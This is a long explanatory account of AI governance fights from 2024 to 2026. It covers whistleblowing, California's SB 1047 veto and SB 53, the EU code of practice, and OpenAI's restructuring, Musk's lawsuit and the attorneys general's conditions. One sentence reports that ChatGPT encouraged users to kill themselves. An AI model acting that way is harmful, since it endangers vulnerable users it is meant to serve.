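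Using internal channels first can also be risky for the employee. The US Supreme Court has ruled that the Dodd-Frank Act, which protects financial whistleblowers, doesn't cover people who complain only to their employer. In *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), AIWI reports that 95% of the retaliation cases the SEC documented involved people who had first reported internally. That figure makes internal reporting look riskier than it is, because most whistleblowers report internally first, including 75% of those in successful SEC cases in 2021. An employee with a serious concern would still be wise to see a lawyer before using the company's hotline, as AIWI advises.

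### SB 1047

A company can rewrite a voluntary policy whenever it likes, so the former employees wanted legal duties too. State Senator Scott Wiener had already introduced a California bill that would impose them, SB 1047, in February 2024. In California, outside groups can formally sponsor a bill, which usually means they help draft it and campaign for it. The sponsors of SB 1047 were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the youth group Encode Justice, and Economic Security California Action.

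The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10^26 computing operations. Before training one, a developer would have to write a safety plan and be able to shut the model down. The developer could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from an attack on critical infrastructure. Early versions would also have created a new state agency, the Frontier Model Division, to supervise developers. The state senate passed the bill 32 to 1 in May 2024.

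The bill's opponents included Google, Meta, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and several Democratic members of Congress. Many of them thought lawmakers should regulate harmful uses of AI rather than the underlying models. They also worried about how the bill would affect models that anyone can download and modify, since a developer can't control what others do with a copy. Some questioned the sponsors' motives. Dan Hendrycks, who directed the Center for AI Safety, had co-founded a company that tested AI systems and might have profited from the bill's audits. He gave up his stake in the company.

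Anthropic wrote to Wiener on July 23, 2024, offering to support the bill if he changed it. It mainly objected to letting the attorney general penalise a developer for inadequate precautions before any harm had occurred. Anthropic argued that nobody knew enough about AI safety to write good rules in advance, and that officials might impose useless ones. It preferred to let companies design their own safety plans and to hold them liable for a catastrophe if the plan had been poor. It also wanted the bill to drop the Frontier Model Division and narrow the protection for whistleblowers.

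Relying on liability after the fact has a serious problem. If a catastrophe costs more than the company is worth, the company can't pay for it, so the threat of a lawsuit won't make it careful enough. Liability also does nothing for people who have already died. Anthropic's approach works better for accidents that are costly but survivable, and it does avoid writing immature methods into law.

On August 15 a committee of the state assembly amended the bill. The amendments removed the Frontier Model Division and the criminal penalty for lying to it. Developers would have to take "reasonable care" instead of giving "reasonable assurance" that a model was safe. The attorney general could seek penalties only after a violation had caused harm or created an imminent threat to public safety, but could still ask a court to order a developer to stop. Wiener said he had accepted several, but not all,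 of Anthropic's proposals.

Dario Amodei then wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom on August 21 that the bill was much improved and that "its benefits likely outweigh its costs", but that Anthropic wasn't certain of this. Supporters could quote the letter as approval, though Amodei did not ask Newsom to sign the bill.

OpenAI publicly opposed the bill the same day. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, argued that the federal government should handle the risks of advanced AI because they concern national security, and that a state law might drive engineers and companies out of California. Wiener replied that the bill applied to any developer doing business in the state, so a company couldn't avoid it by moving its headquarters.

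In a public letter responding to their former employer, Saunders and Kokotajlo pointed out that Altman had repeatedly called for regulation but now opposed an actual bill. On September 9, more than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, asked Newsom to sign the bill. Saunders appeared with Toner at the Senate hearing later that month. "I lost faith that by themselves they would make responsible decisions about AGI," he said, according to TechTarget.

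These employees contradicted the idea that everyone who understood the technology opposed the bill. But they had much less leverage than the staff who brought Altman back in 2023. None of them was threatening to leave if Governor Newsom vetoed the bill, and Newsom didn't depend on their work.

### The veto and SB 53

The legislature passed SB 1047 at the end of August, and Newsom vetoed it on September 29. He objected that it focused on the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public "a false sense of security" if smaller ones turned out to be just as dangerous. He also said it did not account for whether a model was used in a risky setting. He asked a group of experts to advise on a replacement. Its leaders were Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had publicly opposed SB 1047; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, the president of the Carnegie Endowment for International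 Peace; and Jennifer Chayes, a dean at the University of California, Berkeley.

The group published its final report in June 2025. It recommended that companies disclose more about their safety practices, that the state protect whistleblowers and collect reports of dangerous incidents, and that outsiders be able to check companies' claims. Wiener had already introduced a smaller bill, SB 53, which originally covered whistleblower protection and a public computing project. In July he added disclosure requirements that closely followed the report. A proposed requirement for outside audits from 2030 was removed before the final vote.

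Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on September 8, 2025, saying it would prefer a federal law but that AI would keep advancing whether or not Washington agreed on one. Newsom signed the bill on September 29, exactly a year after his veto.

| | SB 1047, as the legislature passed it | SB 53, as Newsom signed it |
|---|---|---|
| Who it covers | Developers of models above 10^26 operations and $100 million in training cost | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with most duties only for those with over $500 million in yearly revenue |
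| Safety plan | Write one, follow it and take reasonable care to prevent critical harm | Write one, publish it and follow it |
| Dangerous models | No release if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | No ban on release |
| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Not required |
| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Reports of incidents | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
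| Penalties | Up to 10% of the cost of the training computation, then up to 30%, after harm or an imminent threat | Up to $1 million for each violation, with no need to show harm |
| Whistleblowers | Employees, plus contractors and unpaid advisers who work on these risks | Employees whose job is to assess or manage these risks |

SB 53 and SB 1047 differ more in what they require than in which models they cover. SB 53 mostly requires companies to publish plans that several of them already had. Newsom's stated reason for vetoing SB 1047 doesn't explain this difference, because SB 53 has the same computing threshold and exempts smaller companies from most of its duties, so it does even less to address dangerous small models.

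The bigger loss for safety advocates was that SB 53 left out the ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. A company can release a model that its own staff consider dangerous as long as its published plan allows the release and the company reports honestly.

Enforcement before harm survived in a limited form in SB 53, which lets California fine a large developer for ignoring its own safety plan or misleading the public about a catastrophic risk, even if nobody gets hurt. But the fines are small, at most $1 million per violation. Under SB 1047, a first violation involving a model that cost $200 million in computing could have cost the developer $20 million. A company could also reduce its risk of being fined under SB 53 by promising less in its plan, although it would have to do so publicly.

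Unlike SB 1047, SB 53 also requires large developers to regularly send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. This matters because companies may use their most powerful models for months before releasing them.

The whistleblower clause comes closest to what the "right to warn" signatories wanted. It covers violations of SB 53 and specific, substantial dangers to public health or safety, as the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Reporting Culture Whistleblowing Track Record* (2025) explains. An employee can therefore report a catastrophic danger that breaks no law. Large companies must provide an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and report to their directors quarterly. AIWI found that OpenAI's January 2026 policy did not mention several of these duties, though the company may carry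 them out anyway.

However, the clause protects reports to managers and public authorities, not to journalists. It also excludes most employees, so a software engineer who discovers a problem outside their job would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law or the company's goodwill. In May 2025, Grassley introduced a federal bill to protect AI whistleblowers, but Congress had not passed it as of January 2026, according to AIWI.

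### The European code

After passing the AI Act, a binding law, the European Union consulted on how general-purpose AI companies should comply with it and produced a voluntary code of practice. Signing and following the code gives a company a recognised way to show that it is obeying the Act, but a company that refuses must still obey the Act and show its compliance some other way. OpenAI and its allies avoided the duties proposed in SB 1047 by defeating the bill. Companies could weaken the wording of the European code, but defeating it would not have removed their duties under the Act.

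The European Commission received about 430 submissions in 2024, and nearly 1,000 participants joined the drafting, including AI developers, academics, copyright holders, and safety and civil rights groups. Independent experts led the work and published three drafts before the final version of July 10, 2025. Bengio, who had endorsed the "right to warn" letter, was one of these experts, so safety advocates had an ally among the lead drafters.

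The experts held separate workshops for the companies that develop the models. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that monitor lobbying, complained in April 2025 that this gave the companies privileged access. The Commission had a practical reason for the workshops, since the code would fail if no major developer signed. The need for signatures also gave every major developer some bargaining power.

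Safety groups did well on substance. Companies that sign the safety chapter must assess their most capable models for four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of human control over AI. They must normally bring in outside evaluators, which SB 53 doesn't require. Civil rights groups did worse, because the four risks don't include discrimination or other threats to fundamental rights.

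Companies won more privacy under the code. They send their full safety reports to the EU's AI Office and have to publish only summaries, and only when doing so helps to deal with the risks. They can also skip outside evaluation in some cases, such as when a model is similar to one already shown to be safe. The code treats protection from retaliation as one sign of a healthy safety culture. This is weaker than a separate right for whistleblowers, although EU law already provides some protection.

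OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the code. Meta refused, saying that the code went beyond the Act, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. In August 2025 OpenAI suggested to Newsom that California treat companies that followed the European code as complying with the state's rules.

### Did the companies' support weaken the laws?

Proving that a particular submission changed a law is difficult. The best evidence is a public request, a matching change that follows it, and a legislator's acknowledgement of who asked for it. The August 2024 amendments to SB 1047 meet all three conditions for Anthropic. But other critics also disliked the Frontier Model Division, and Wiener might have dropped it without Anthropic's letter. A company may also ask for more than it expects to get, so the share of its requests that a legislator accepts is a poor measure of its influence.

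SB 53 is harder to attribute because its disclosure duties resemble what Anthropic wanted, what the governor's experts recommended and what safety groups had long requested. Tracing a clause of the European code to one group is harder still, because nearly 1,000 people took part in drafting it.

A company can support a principle in public and lobby against it in private. David Evan Harris, who used to work at Meta, told the September 2024 Senate hearing that companies call for regulation while their lobbyists try to kill or "hobble" every bill (*Former OpenAI, Meta, Google officials urge Congress to adopt AI safety, transparency*, 2024). The Information has reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies lobbied against laws with whistleblower protections, arguing that such laws could expose trade secrets. Anthropic's request to narrow the whistleblower clause in SB 1047 is consistent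 with that report, though the company later endorsed SB 53, which also had a whistleblower clause.

Defenders of compromise reply that a strong bill protects nobody if it fails, and that a governor worried about losing an industry can more easily sign a bill that a leading company says it can accept. The two California bills only partly support this argument. Wiener made large concessions on SB 1047, and Newsom vetoed it anyway. SB 53 passed with Anthropic's support, but it also required much less and followed advice from Newsom's own experts, which probably mattered more to him than any company's endorsement.

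A compromise in one state can also lead legislators in another to accept less. In June 2025 New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, which would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, after legislators had agreed to replace much of it, including the ban on release, with language modelled on California's SB 53.

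## 2024 to October 2025: the campaign against OpenAI's restructuring

While legislators argued over new duties for AI companies, safety advocates were also trying to keep OpenAI's business under the control of its nonprofit, which already had a legal duty to serve humanity. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end that control.

### The December 2024 proposal

On December 27, OpenAI (2024) announced a plan to turn its for-profit subsidiary into a Delaware PBC with ordinary shares. The PBC would "run and control" OpenAI's business. The nonprofit would swap its existing financial interest for shares, at a value set by independent advisers. It would also hire staff to run charitable projects in fields such as health care, education and science.

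OpenAI said it needed to restructure to raise money. In 2019 it had expected to need about $10 billion to build AGI. By the end of 2024 large companies were putting hundreds of billions into AI, and investors wanted conventional shares. Until then, OpenAI had offered them a capped return from a company that could legally decide never to make a profit and whose board had dismissed Altman without consulting them.

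Investors in OpenAI's $6.6 billion funding round of October 2024 gave the company two years to convert. SoftBank, a Japanese investment company, later agreed to invest $30 billion, but could claw back $10 billion if the restructuring failed.

The idea predated both these deadlines and the crisis of November 2023. In February 2022 Altman shared restructuring plans with Microsoft, and one aim was to remove the nonprofit "from formal control". Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers summarised this evidence from Elon Musk's lawsuit in her *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026).

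Under the December plan, the nonprofit would have become a minority shareholder with no power to direct the business. The PBC's directors would have had to balance the mission against investors' returns, whereas the old company's operating agreement put the mission first. The plan would probably have removed the profit caps too, since ordinary shares have none.

Miles Brundage, who had led OpenAI's work on AI policy, saw "red flags" in the plan, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's pivot to "public benefit" model draws criticism from former executives* (2024). He worried that a rich nonprofit doing charitable work on the side would leave the PBC free to become a "normal company". He thought the mission should govern product decisions, including prices and safety measures.

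### Why the critics wrote to two officials

Most critics of the restructuring had no vote and no right to sue, so they appealed to the attorneys general of Delaware and California, Kathy Jennings and Rob Bonta, who could sue to protect the nonprofit's purpose.

The two attorneys general also stood to lose some of their own authority, as Tyler Whitmer, a former commercial litigator who founded LASST, explained in the 80,000 Hours podcast episode *OpenAI*. They supervised the charity, and because the charity managed the business, they could oversee the business too. If the charity and the business separated, the attorneys general would supervise a grantmaker, while the people building AGI would answer to shareholders.

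In December 2024, before the campaign was fully under way, Jennings filed a brief in Musk's lawsuit that said her office would scrutinise any restructuring. But attorneys general rarely take a charity of this size to court. Michael Dorff, a law professor at UCLA, said that the officials' right to sue was nothing special, and that "what's unusual is that the AG might actually do something about it." Both attorneys general were elected politicians facing one of the most powerful companies in California, so the campaign mainly had to persuade them to use a power they already had.

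### The argument of the April 2025 letter

The open letter Not for Private Gain (2025) made the legal case. Its organisers included Page Hedley, who had worked at OpenAI in 2017 and 2018, and its signatories included Whitmer, two staff members of the advocacy group Encode (formerly Encode Justice, one of the sponsors of SB 1047), and ten former OpenAI employees, counting Hedley. Geoffrey Hinton signed it, as did Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales, the economists who wrote about "amoral drift". The argument has six steps:

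1. The nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, as amended in 2020, gives it a specific purpose, which is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity and not to enrich any private person. Building AGI is one way to pursue that purpose.
2. The directors of a charity with a limited purpose have a special duty to advance it. In *Oberly v. Kirby* (1991), the Delaware Supreme Court said that any action posing a "palpable and identifiable threat" to the charity's goals is beyond its legal powers.
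3. Control of OpenAI is the nonprofit's best means of pursuing its purpose. Altman told the US Senate in May 2023 that OpenAI's structure kept it focused on its mission, and he listed nonprofit control, the profit caps and the directors' duty to the mission among the reasons.
4. The restructuring would give up this control.
5. No price could make up for the loss, because no amount of money would buy the nonprofit the same influence over AGI.
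6. The restructuring would therefore breach the directors' duty, and the attorneys general should stop it.

To support the fifth step, the letter cited a 2002 case in which Pennsylvania's attorney general sued to stop a charitable trust from selling its controlling stake in the Hershey chocolate company. The court thought that even a premium price would be inadequate, since few trusts ever control such a company. The letter also gave the analogy of a nonprofit for safe nuclear technology selling its control of the Manhattan Project in 1943 to fund other good causes.

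The first two steps are the strongest, because they rest on the text of the certificate and on a ruling from the state where OpenAI is incorporated. The third is more open to doubt because, by the signatories' own account, OpenAI had cut back its safety testing, broken a promise about computing power for safety research and coerced departing staff, all under the nonprofit's control. They anticipated this objection in a footnote, saying that the remedy for an unenforced duty is to enforce it. That is a fair answer only if someone is willing to enforce it, so they also asked the officials to see that the board got independent members, expertise, staff and a budget.

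The letter then disputed OpenAI's reasons for the plan. It argued that staying competitive serves the mission only if humanity is better off when OpenAI wins, and that the duty OpenAI now wanted to drop was the main thing that set it apart from its rivals. If OpenAI worried that China might build AGI first, the letter said, it could help another American company. If investors disliked the unfamiliar profit caps, OpenAI could simplify them without removing the nonprofit's control.

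This last point is less convincing than the others. Investors had reason to care about control as well as caps on their returns, because they had watched the nonprofit's board nearly wreck the company in 2023. Zingales thought control was the real issue. He argued that a cap of 100 times the investment hardly limited OpenAI's ability to raise money, and that the purpose of moving control was to overrule the mandate to benefit humanity.

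### The changed plan and OpenAI's reply

On May 5, 2025, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control after all. The subsidiary would still become a PBC and remove its profit caps. In a letter to staff that OpenAI (2025) published, Altman said the caps had made sense when one company seemed likely to dominate AGI, but not in a world with many AGI companies.

| | Structure from 2019 | December 2024 plan | May 2025 plan |
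|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs the business | The nonprofit's board | The PBC's board, with the nonprofit as a minority shareholder | The PBC's board, which the nonprofit appoints and can remove |
| Mission and profit | Mission comes first | Directors balance them | Directors balance them |
| Who can enforce the mission | Attorneys general | Shareholders of the PBC | Attorneys general against the nonprofit, shareholders against the PBC |
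| Investors' returns | Capped | Reportedly uncapped | Uncapped |
| Who owns AGI | The nonprofit | Presumably the PBC | Apparently the PBC, with access for the nonprofit |
| Promise to assist a safer rival | In the Charter | Not stated | Not stated |

Ten days later OpenAI's lawyers sent Bonta a 13-page letter, *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025). It formally answered a petition from a group of California charities, but it also contains OpenAI's answers to much of the Not For Private Gain argument.

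OpenAI did not dispute that the mission came first. It replied that the nonprofit would keep control, since it alone would appoint the PBC's directors, it could remove them at any time for any reason, and any sale or change of mission would need its consent. The PBC would have the same mission as the nonprofit.

OpenAI's lawyers also defended the argument that it had to keep up with its competitors. Musk's xAI had raised more than $12 billion, Meta planned to spend up to $65 billion that year, and Google had committed $75 billion. If OpenAI couldn't keep up, the lawyers wrote, a few companies with no charitable purpose would control AGI. They said many potential investors had declined to join recent funding rounds because of OpenAI's structure.

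Obsolete's *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General*, which first reported the letter, said this contradicted an earlier report that OpenAI's October 2024 round had attracted more money than it needed. Both could be true, since some investors may have stayed away while others competed to invest. If so, the structure had not yet stopped OpenAI from raising money.

OpenAI's reply on control is valid but incomplete. Directors who can be removed at any time have a strong reason to listen to the people who appointed them. Whitmer answered that this was "a far cry" from the old arrangement. Suppose delaying a model would slightly reduce the risk of a catastrophe but cost investors billions. Under the old operating agreement, the company's managers had to put the mission first. A PBC's directors could lawfully weigh the risk against investors' losses and release the model. To stop them, the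 nonprofit would have to notice in time and threaten to replace them.

The organisers of the April letter published a follow-up in Tech Policy Press, *OpenAI must remain accountable to the public and its charitable purpose*. They found that the profit caps were gone and that the other five safeguards they had listed were still at risk. They wrote that the mission would play a much weaker role in the new structure, and suggested writing the priority of mission over profit into the PBC's certificate of incorporation, where it would bind the directors directly.

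### Charities, watchdogs and former employees

The California petition came from a coalition of more than 50 nonprofits and community groups. The coalition argued that OpenAI held all of its assets in trust for charity and had failed to protect them. It wanted Bonta to have those assets properly valued and then given to charities "fully independent of OpenAI". It modeled this proposal on the 1990s conversions of nonprofit health providers in California into for-profit companies.

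OpenAI's lawyers replied that a special statute governed those health cases. They said the nonprofit's charitable assets were mainly its stakes in the business, which it still owned, and that it had transferred other assets to the business in 2019 for a stake that matched an independent valuation. They compared OpenAI with Mozilla, a foundation that owns the company that makes the Firefox browser.

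OpenAI was also trying to win over the charities. In April 2025 it appointed a commission to advise the nonprofit on its giving, whose members included Dolores Huerta, who co-founded the United Farm Workers union, and Robert Ross, a former head of The California Endowment. OpenAI asked each of the petitioners for ideas.

Two watchdog groups, The Midas Project and the Tech Oversight Project, compiled "The OpenAI Files", a collection of evidence about the company's leaders and conduct. According to Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era*, the Files documented potential conflicts of interest for three directors whom OpenAI called independent. Bret Taylor, Adam D'Angelo and Adebayo Ogunlesi each ran businesses that bought from OpenAI or stood to gain from its growth. This mattered legally as well as politically, because courts defer much less to directors who have a personal stake in a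 decision.

The Midas Project also said OpenAI might be one of the worst-performing nonprofits in history from the public's point of view, because it had given up so much of the public's share of future profits. The size of that loss depends on how valuable AGI turns out to be. Some of the caps on investors' returns were generous. In 2023 Microsoft had invested $10 billion for up to $60 billion in return, a limit that would rise by 20% a year from 2025 and reach about $370 billion by 2034. But *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era* used estimates by the economist Anton Korinek to describe a scenario in which OpenAI was worth $30.9 trillion. With the caps in place, Microsoft would then have received less than 1% of the total and the nonprofit most of the rest.

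In April 2025 a group of former employees asked to file a brief supporting Musk against OpenAI's attempt to have his lawsuit dismissed. They described nonprofit control as "a crucial part" of OpenAI's strategy and said it had helped the company recruit, because people had taken jobs there partly on a promise that OpenAI now proposed to break. A month later OpenAI's lawyers quoted the same passages to Bonta as evidence that the 2019 structure had served the mission well.

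### Musk's lawsuit

Musk helped found OpenAI in 2015 and gave it about $38 million between 2016 and 2020. He left its board in February 2018. In August 2024 he sued OpenAI, Altman and Greg Brockman in federal court in California, and that November he expanded the complaint to 26 claims, some against Microsoft.

Musk's most important claim was that his donations had created a charitable trust, which obliges the recipient of a gift to use it for a particular charitable purpose. He said he had given the money on condition that OpenAI remain a nonprofit and share its technology openly. If that was right, OpenAI had broken the terms of the trust by becoming a business.

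Musk asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that would have frozen the restructuring until a trial. Fortune (2025) reported that at a hearing in February 2025, Gonzalez Rogers called the case "billionaires vs. billionaires" and asked why anyone would give tens of millions of dollars "on a handshake". Musk's lawyer said that Musk and Altman had been very close and that their relationship was "built on trust".

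She refused the injunction on March 4. No contract or gift agreement set out any conditions, and the emails between the founders supported both sides. Some evidence suggested that Musk himself had considered turning OpenAI into a for-profit company. She therefore considered it "a toss-up" whether a trust existed, and that wasn't enough for an injunction (the order is quoted in Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*).

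She also offered Musk an early trial on this claim. She wrote that if a trust existed and OpenAI had breached it, fairness would favour preserving OpenAI's corporate form in the meantime. According to Local News Matters, she agreed that using the public's money to fund a nonprofit's conversion into a for-profit causes "significant and irreparable harm".

The journalist Garrison Lovely, who writes Obsolete, thought most of the press had misread the ruling as a defeat for Musk. In Lovely's *What the headlines miss about the latest decision* (2025), Dorff called the ruling "a big win". A charity is supposed to change its purpose only when the old one is defunct, as the March of Dimes did after polio was nearly eradicated, and OpenAI's purpose plainly was not defunct. Dorff added that directors who breached their duty of loyalty could be personally liable for the nonprofit's losses. A former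 OpenAI employee put Musk's chances above 75% if he had the right to sue.

Another post, *A different take on the Musk v OpenAI preliminary injunction*, read the ruling more narrowly. That reading fits the text better, because in the sentence about fairness the judge assumed both a trust and a breach, which Musk still had to prove. The ruling was still bad news for OpenAI's directors, because a federal judge had called the legality of the restructuring a serious question and had repeatedly pointed out that the attorneys general had a clear right to raise it.

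In January 2026 Gonzalez Rogers decided that Musk had the right to sue. Until 1964 only California's attorney general could enforce a charitable trust there. The state's supreme court then extended the right to people with a special interest in the trust. Gonzalez Rogers held that a donor who creates a trust has such an interest, even if the money went through intermediaries, as Musk's did. Her ruling doesn't bind other courts, but it suggests that major donors to a Californian charity may be able to enforce its promises when officials won't.

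Her order also described evidence from the lawsuit. In November 2017, after telling Musk that he wanted to keep the nonprofit structure, Brockman wrote in his private notes that he "cannot say that we are committed to the non-profit". If OpenAI became a benefit corporation three months later, he wrote, "then it was a lie". In 2018, a Microsoft executive who saw Altman's commercial plans wondered whether OpenAI's big donors knew about them.

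Other evidence suggested that Musk had known for years. Altman sent him a draft term sheet for the capped-profit company in August 2018 and a draft of the announcement in March 2019, but Musk replied to neither. In September 2020 he wrote publicly that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft". Musk argued that the change had happened gradually and that he couldn't have known its full extent until 2023. For instance, OpenAI had told him that investors should never expect a profit, and no evidence showed that Altman had told him how high the caps were. The judge left the question of timing to a jury.

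Fortune (2026) reported that Musk dropped his fraud claims shortly before the trial, leaving claims of breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment. He also accused Microsoft of aiding the breach. He wanted $150 billion in damages, Altman's removal and the reversal of the 2025 restructuring. OpenAI said it had never promised to stay a nonprofit forever, that Musk knew this, and that he was trying to damage a competitor. The law professors John Coates (Harvard) and Daniel Hemel (New York University) told the court they saw nothing wrong with the for-profit company, which had made the nonprofit very rich.

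On May 18, 2026, after three weeks of testimony and less than two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. He had three years to sue for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment, according to The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*, so the cut-off dates were August 2021 and August 2022. For the claim against Microsoft, which Musk had sued later, the date was apparently November 2021. The jury was advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers accepted its finding and dismissed the claims.

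Musk called this a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal. OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, said the jury had found that Musk's stories were "just that: stories, not facts". Savitt overstated the verdict, because the jurors never decided whether a trust existed or whether OpenAI had broken it. But a time limit is more than a technicality, since it stops a donor from watching a company grow for years and then asking a court to undo everything its investors have paid for. Musk's 2020 comment about Microsoft gave the jury good reason to think he had waited too long.

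The result is a problem for anyone trying to enforce an AI company's founding promises through a donor's lawsuit. OpenAI changed in steps, and a donor who sued over the first step, in 2019, would have been challenging a capped-profit company that the nonprofit still firmly controlled. By the time the change looked drastic, the deadline for suing over the early steps had passed.

### An unwelcome ally, subpoenas and different aims

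Musk's lawsuit helped OpenAI's other critics by making private documents public and keeping the restructuring in court. But Musk owned xAI, which would gain if OpenAI did badly. In February 2025 he offered to buy the nonprofit for $97.4 billion. OpenAI dismissed the bid as a sham, but the California charities used it as evidence of what OpenAI's assets were worth.

OpenAI's lawyers stressed the connection in their letter to Bonta, naming Musk nearly twenty times and writing that the charities' positions "echo those of OpenAI's competitors". Orson Aguilar, one of the coalition's leaders, complained that OpenAI was implying "that we are working with Musk". At about the same time, OpenAI was emailing members of the coalition to propose a partnership based on trust.

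The organisers of Not For Private Gain had been careful to stay separate from Musk's case, writing to the attorneys general instead of joining it. They said that no signatory worked for a competitor and that they had taken no money from competitors, including Musk. Todor Markov, the former OpenAI employee who had moved to Anthropic, did not sign the letter.

The former employees who filed the brief were less able to distance themselves from Musk, because they could only address the judge by taking a side in his case. The attorneys general kept their distance from him, and in April 2025 Bonta's office refused Musk permission to sue on California's behalf.

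OpenAI also sent subpoenas to small nonprofits that had criticized it. A company can reasonably ask whether a competitor is secretly funding a campaign against it, and the attorneys general might have wanted to know too.

Answering a subpoena is a much heavier burden for a small nonprofit than for a large company, though. Even if it has nothing to hide, a nonprofit with a handful of staff has to find a lawyer, search its files and reassure its donors. Other small groups could see that they might face the same burden if they opposed OpenAI.

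The critics also wanted different outcomes. The California charities wanted OpenAI's assets to go to independent charities. Not For Private Gain argued that the nonprofit should keep control of the technology and that no sum could replace that control. If the nonprofit sold its control at a high price, the charities would get much of what they had asked for, but Not For Private Gain would not.

OpenAI could take advantage of this, because a company that expects to be worth hundreds of billions of dollars can offer charities a great deal without letting anyone slow down its research. But the two groups were also useful to each other. More than 50 Californian organisations could get the attention of an elected attorney general, and the law professors and former employees could tell the officials which powers were at stake.

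### Why OpenAI changed its plan

Taylor and Altman said that OpenAI kept the nonprofit in control after hearing from civic leaders and holding talks with the two attorneys general. Companies rarely credit regulators and critics for their decisions, and this explanation fits the timing. The judge questioned the restructuring in March, the charities and the former employees filed their documents in April, and OpenAI announced its decision on May 5.

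The attorneys general probably mattered most, because they were the only people on that list who could have sued immediately with undisputed standing. Jennings had been watching since December, so the April letter can't have first drawn her attention. Whitmer thinks public advocacy gave the officials "the courage of their convictions" against a rich opponent. He helped lead the campaign and has an interest in saying so, but the claim is plausible, since the officials took a risk by confronting OpenAI and could see from the letter that three Nobel laureates and several prominent law professors would back them.

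OpenAI also gave up little by making the change. Taylor described the new plan as "extremely close" to the existing structure, but investors were pleased with it. Altman said it worked "well enough for investors that they're happy to continue to fund us", according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI to File Scaled-Back Restructuring That Keeps Nonprofit in Charge*. SoftBank's finance chief said that from the company's perspective "nothing has really changed". Investors were getting ordinary shares with no caps on returns, in a company whose directors had to consider investors' interests. OpenAI may have concluded that it could promise its critics nonprofit "control" while still giving investors most of what they had wanted in December.

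Even so, the May plan was a real retreat. The nonprofit would choose and could dismiss the PBC's directors, powers it would not have had under the December plan, and the attorneys general would still supervise a charity with power over the business. Jennings didn't treat the matter as settled, and said she would check that the nonprofit "retains appropriate control" (quoted in Axios, *Where OpenAI's for-profit switcheroo leaves Sam Altman*, 2025).

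Safety became a larger part of the talks over the summer, after reports that ChatGPT had encouraged users to kill themselves. In September the two attorneys general wrote to OpenAI's board that "the recent deaths are unacceptable" and that its charitable mission obliged it to make its products safe. They said they would enforce that obligation.

OpenAI also had leverage. Its executives reportedly discussed leaving California if they couldn't restructure, although Altman later said he had assured Bonta that OpenAI wouldn't threaten to leave. Bonta and Jennings also had to consider what would happen to OpenAI, and to the many people whose jobs and savings depended on it, if investors demanded their money back.

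In October 2025 both officials allowed the restructuring, without the caps but with conditions. One condition required the PBC's certificate of incorporation to put the mission ahead of profit, though only in decisions about safety and security. This came close to what the organisers of Not For Private Gain had asked for after the May announcement.

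## October 2025 to December 2026: OpenAI's agreement with the attorneys general in practice

The conditions are in a memorandum of understanding that OpenAI signed with California on October 27, 2025, and a statement of no objection that Delaware issued the next day. Together, the two documents contain 20 commitments by OpenAI, whose nonprofit is now called the OpenAI Foundation.

Not For Private Gain had campaigned against the restructuring. Its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) called the result contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission but a substantial improvement on the December 2024 plan.

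### The main commitments

The nonprofit controls the PBC through a special class of shares, Class N, much as Anthropic's Trust uses its Class T shares. As long as the nonprofit holds them, only its board can appoint the PBC's directors, according to the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). The board can also remove directors, and the PBC needs the board's written approval to change the mission, sell major assets or give any other shares a vote on directors.

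Other shareholders can remove directors too. Removal takes a two-thirds vote, and they can't remove more than a third of the board in any 12-month period. The nonprofit received 26% of the PBC's shares, so if it opposed a removal, about 90% of the remaining shares would have to support it. That protection will weaken if OpenAI sells new shares and the nonprofit's portion shrinks.

The PBC's directors may balance the mission against shareholders' returns on most questions, but the certificate of incorporation requires them to consider only the mission on safety and security. This requirement answers one of the critics' objections to the May 2025 plan.

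Under the rule, a director could still make a commercial case for a release by arguing, as OpenAI's lawyers did to Rob Bonta in May 2025, that falling behind would leave AGI to companies with no charitable purpose. The rule also doesn't explicitly cover decisions such as lobbying, where OpenAI's commercial interests might conflict with its mission. OpenAI has not publicly explained what it counts as a safety or security decision, except that the category includes everything the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) decides.

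The SSC, a committee of the nonprofit's board, can require the PBC to reduce a risk and can halt the release of a model. The PBC must also supply the nonprofit with staff, research and technology free of charge when the nonprofit reasonably needs them. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the nonprofit's board decides.

The nonprofit's 26% stake was worth about $130 billion in October 2025 and close to $200 billion by September 2026. The nonprofit also holds a warrant, which gives it the right to receive more shares if the value of the PBC's shares rises at least tenfold within 15 years. OpenAI hasn't said how many shares the warrant covers. The October 2025 figures imply that the company was worth about $500 billion, so it would have to be worth roughly $5 trillion to meet that condition if the number of shares stayed the same.

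Not For Private Gain raised the concern that the warrant gives the nonprofit a reason to prefer speed when the public might need caution. The incentive is weaker than an executive's stock options because the directors would not receive the money themselves. But a tenfold rise would pay for a great deal of charity, and a director could easily come to see a delay as harming the people that charity would help.

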